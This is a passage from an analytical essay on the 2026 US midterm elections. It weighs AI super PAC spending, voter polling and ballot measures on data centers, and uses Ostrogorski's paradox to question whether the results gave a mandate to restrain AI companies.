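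Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove 1% of votes, the least of any option he offered, as reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Yet when Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same event as Buchanan that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

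The industry's spending had little success in the close races. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Sataua reports. The most they spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. AI and crypto super PACs had backed the losing side in 9 of the 12 competitive races decided by November 4, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

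Such groups can still cite high win rates because they also back candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans with money from either network lost. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat with money from Leading the Future beat a Republican on whom Public First had spent more than three times as much. Voters were probably rejecting Republicans more than any view of AI. A better test would compare Republicans who took the industry's money with similar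 Republicans who didn't.

### Whether a majority is a mandate

Several people presented the election as a verdict on technology elites. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". After the votes on the ballot measures, Senator Edward Markey said technology executives would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas they were going to get (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Climate Power promoted an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*).

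When a majority votes for candidates who promised to restrain the companies, it doesn't follow that a majority told them to do it, as the argument for a mandate claims, because a vote for a candidate covers all her policies at once. Suppose Adams and Baker disagree about housing, health care and AI testing, and each voter chooses whoever agrees with her on at least two of the three. Adams can then win even if most voters prefer Baker's position on AI testing.

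| Share of voters | Agree on housing with | Agree on health care with | Agree on AI testing with | Vote for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Adams | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| 20% | Baker | Adams | Baker | Baker |
| 20% | Baker | Baker | Adams | Baker |
| 40% | Adams | Adams | Adams | Adams |

Baker wins by 60% to 40%, although on each issue 60% of voters agree with Adams. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If Baker opposed AI testing, she could claim a mandate against it even though most voters wanted it. In the actual midterms, the Democratic coalition was united against Trump but split over which issues matter most, Edwards-Levy (2026) reports in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. AI drove 1% of votes, so the result in Congress is very weak evidence of what voters want done about it.

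The ballot measures are much stronger evidence because voters answered one question about a definite proposal. A town that voted to limit data centers has instructed its officials to do so, but it hasn't told Congress to pause frontier AI. Markey's subpoenas don't need a mandate, because congressional committees can investigate on their own authority. Widespread public concern is reason enough for them to find out what the companies are doing.

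Polls avoid Ostrogorski's paradox by asking about one issue at a time, but a majority can oppose the same thing and still disagree about what it wants. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. When asked to choose a petition, 17% of the same people picked the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one, and the rest wouldn't sign any. A politician could truthfully say that nearly two thirds of the public want action on AI without knowing whether they want her to restrain it or promote it.

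Many of these people are also unsure. Bores told Gioino that with AI even the questions are still "up for grabs", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the people have already decided. The experiment supports him. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised worries about jobs mostly among people who started out optimistic. Since one short statement can soften these opinions, they are a poor basis for claiming to know the people's will.

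This objection can go too far, however, because legislatures could hardly pass anything if disagreement disqualified a majority. Public division also doesn't justify leaving the decision to the companies, since their executives disagree with each other too and far fewer people chose them. On some questions, majorities of both parties agree. An Economist/YouGov poll reported by Axios found that 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast.

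Republican voters can reasonably complain that their own representatives disagree with them on data centers without believing in a corrupt elite. In the Blue Rose research, Trump voters opposed building data centers close to where people live by 50% to 28%. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

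A legislator can make the same complaint honestly by saying "most of my constituents" instead of "the people". She could tell Ruth's town that a large majority doesn't want AI companies to decide by themselves but hasn't agreed on who should decide instead, and that Carl has a right to argue for leaving the companies alone.
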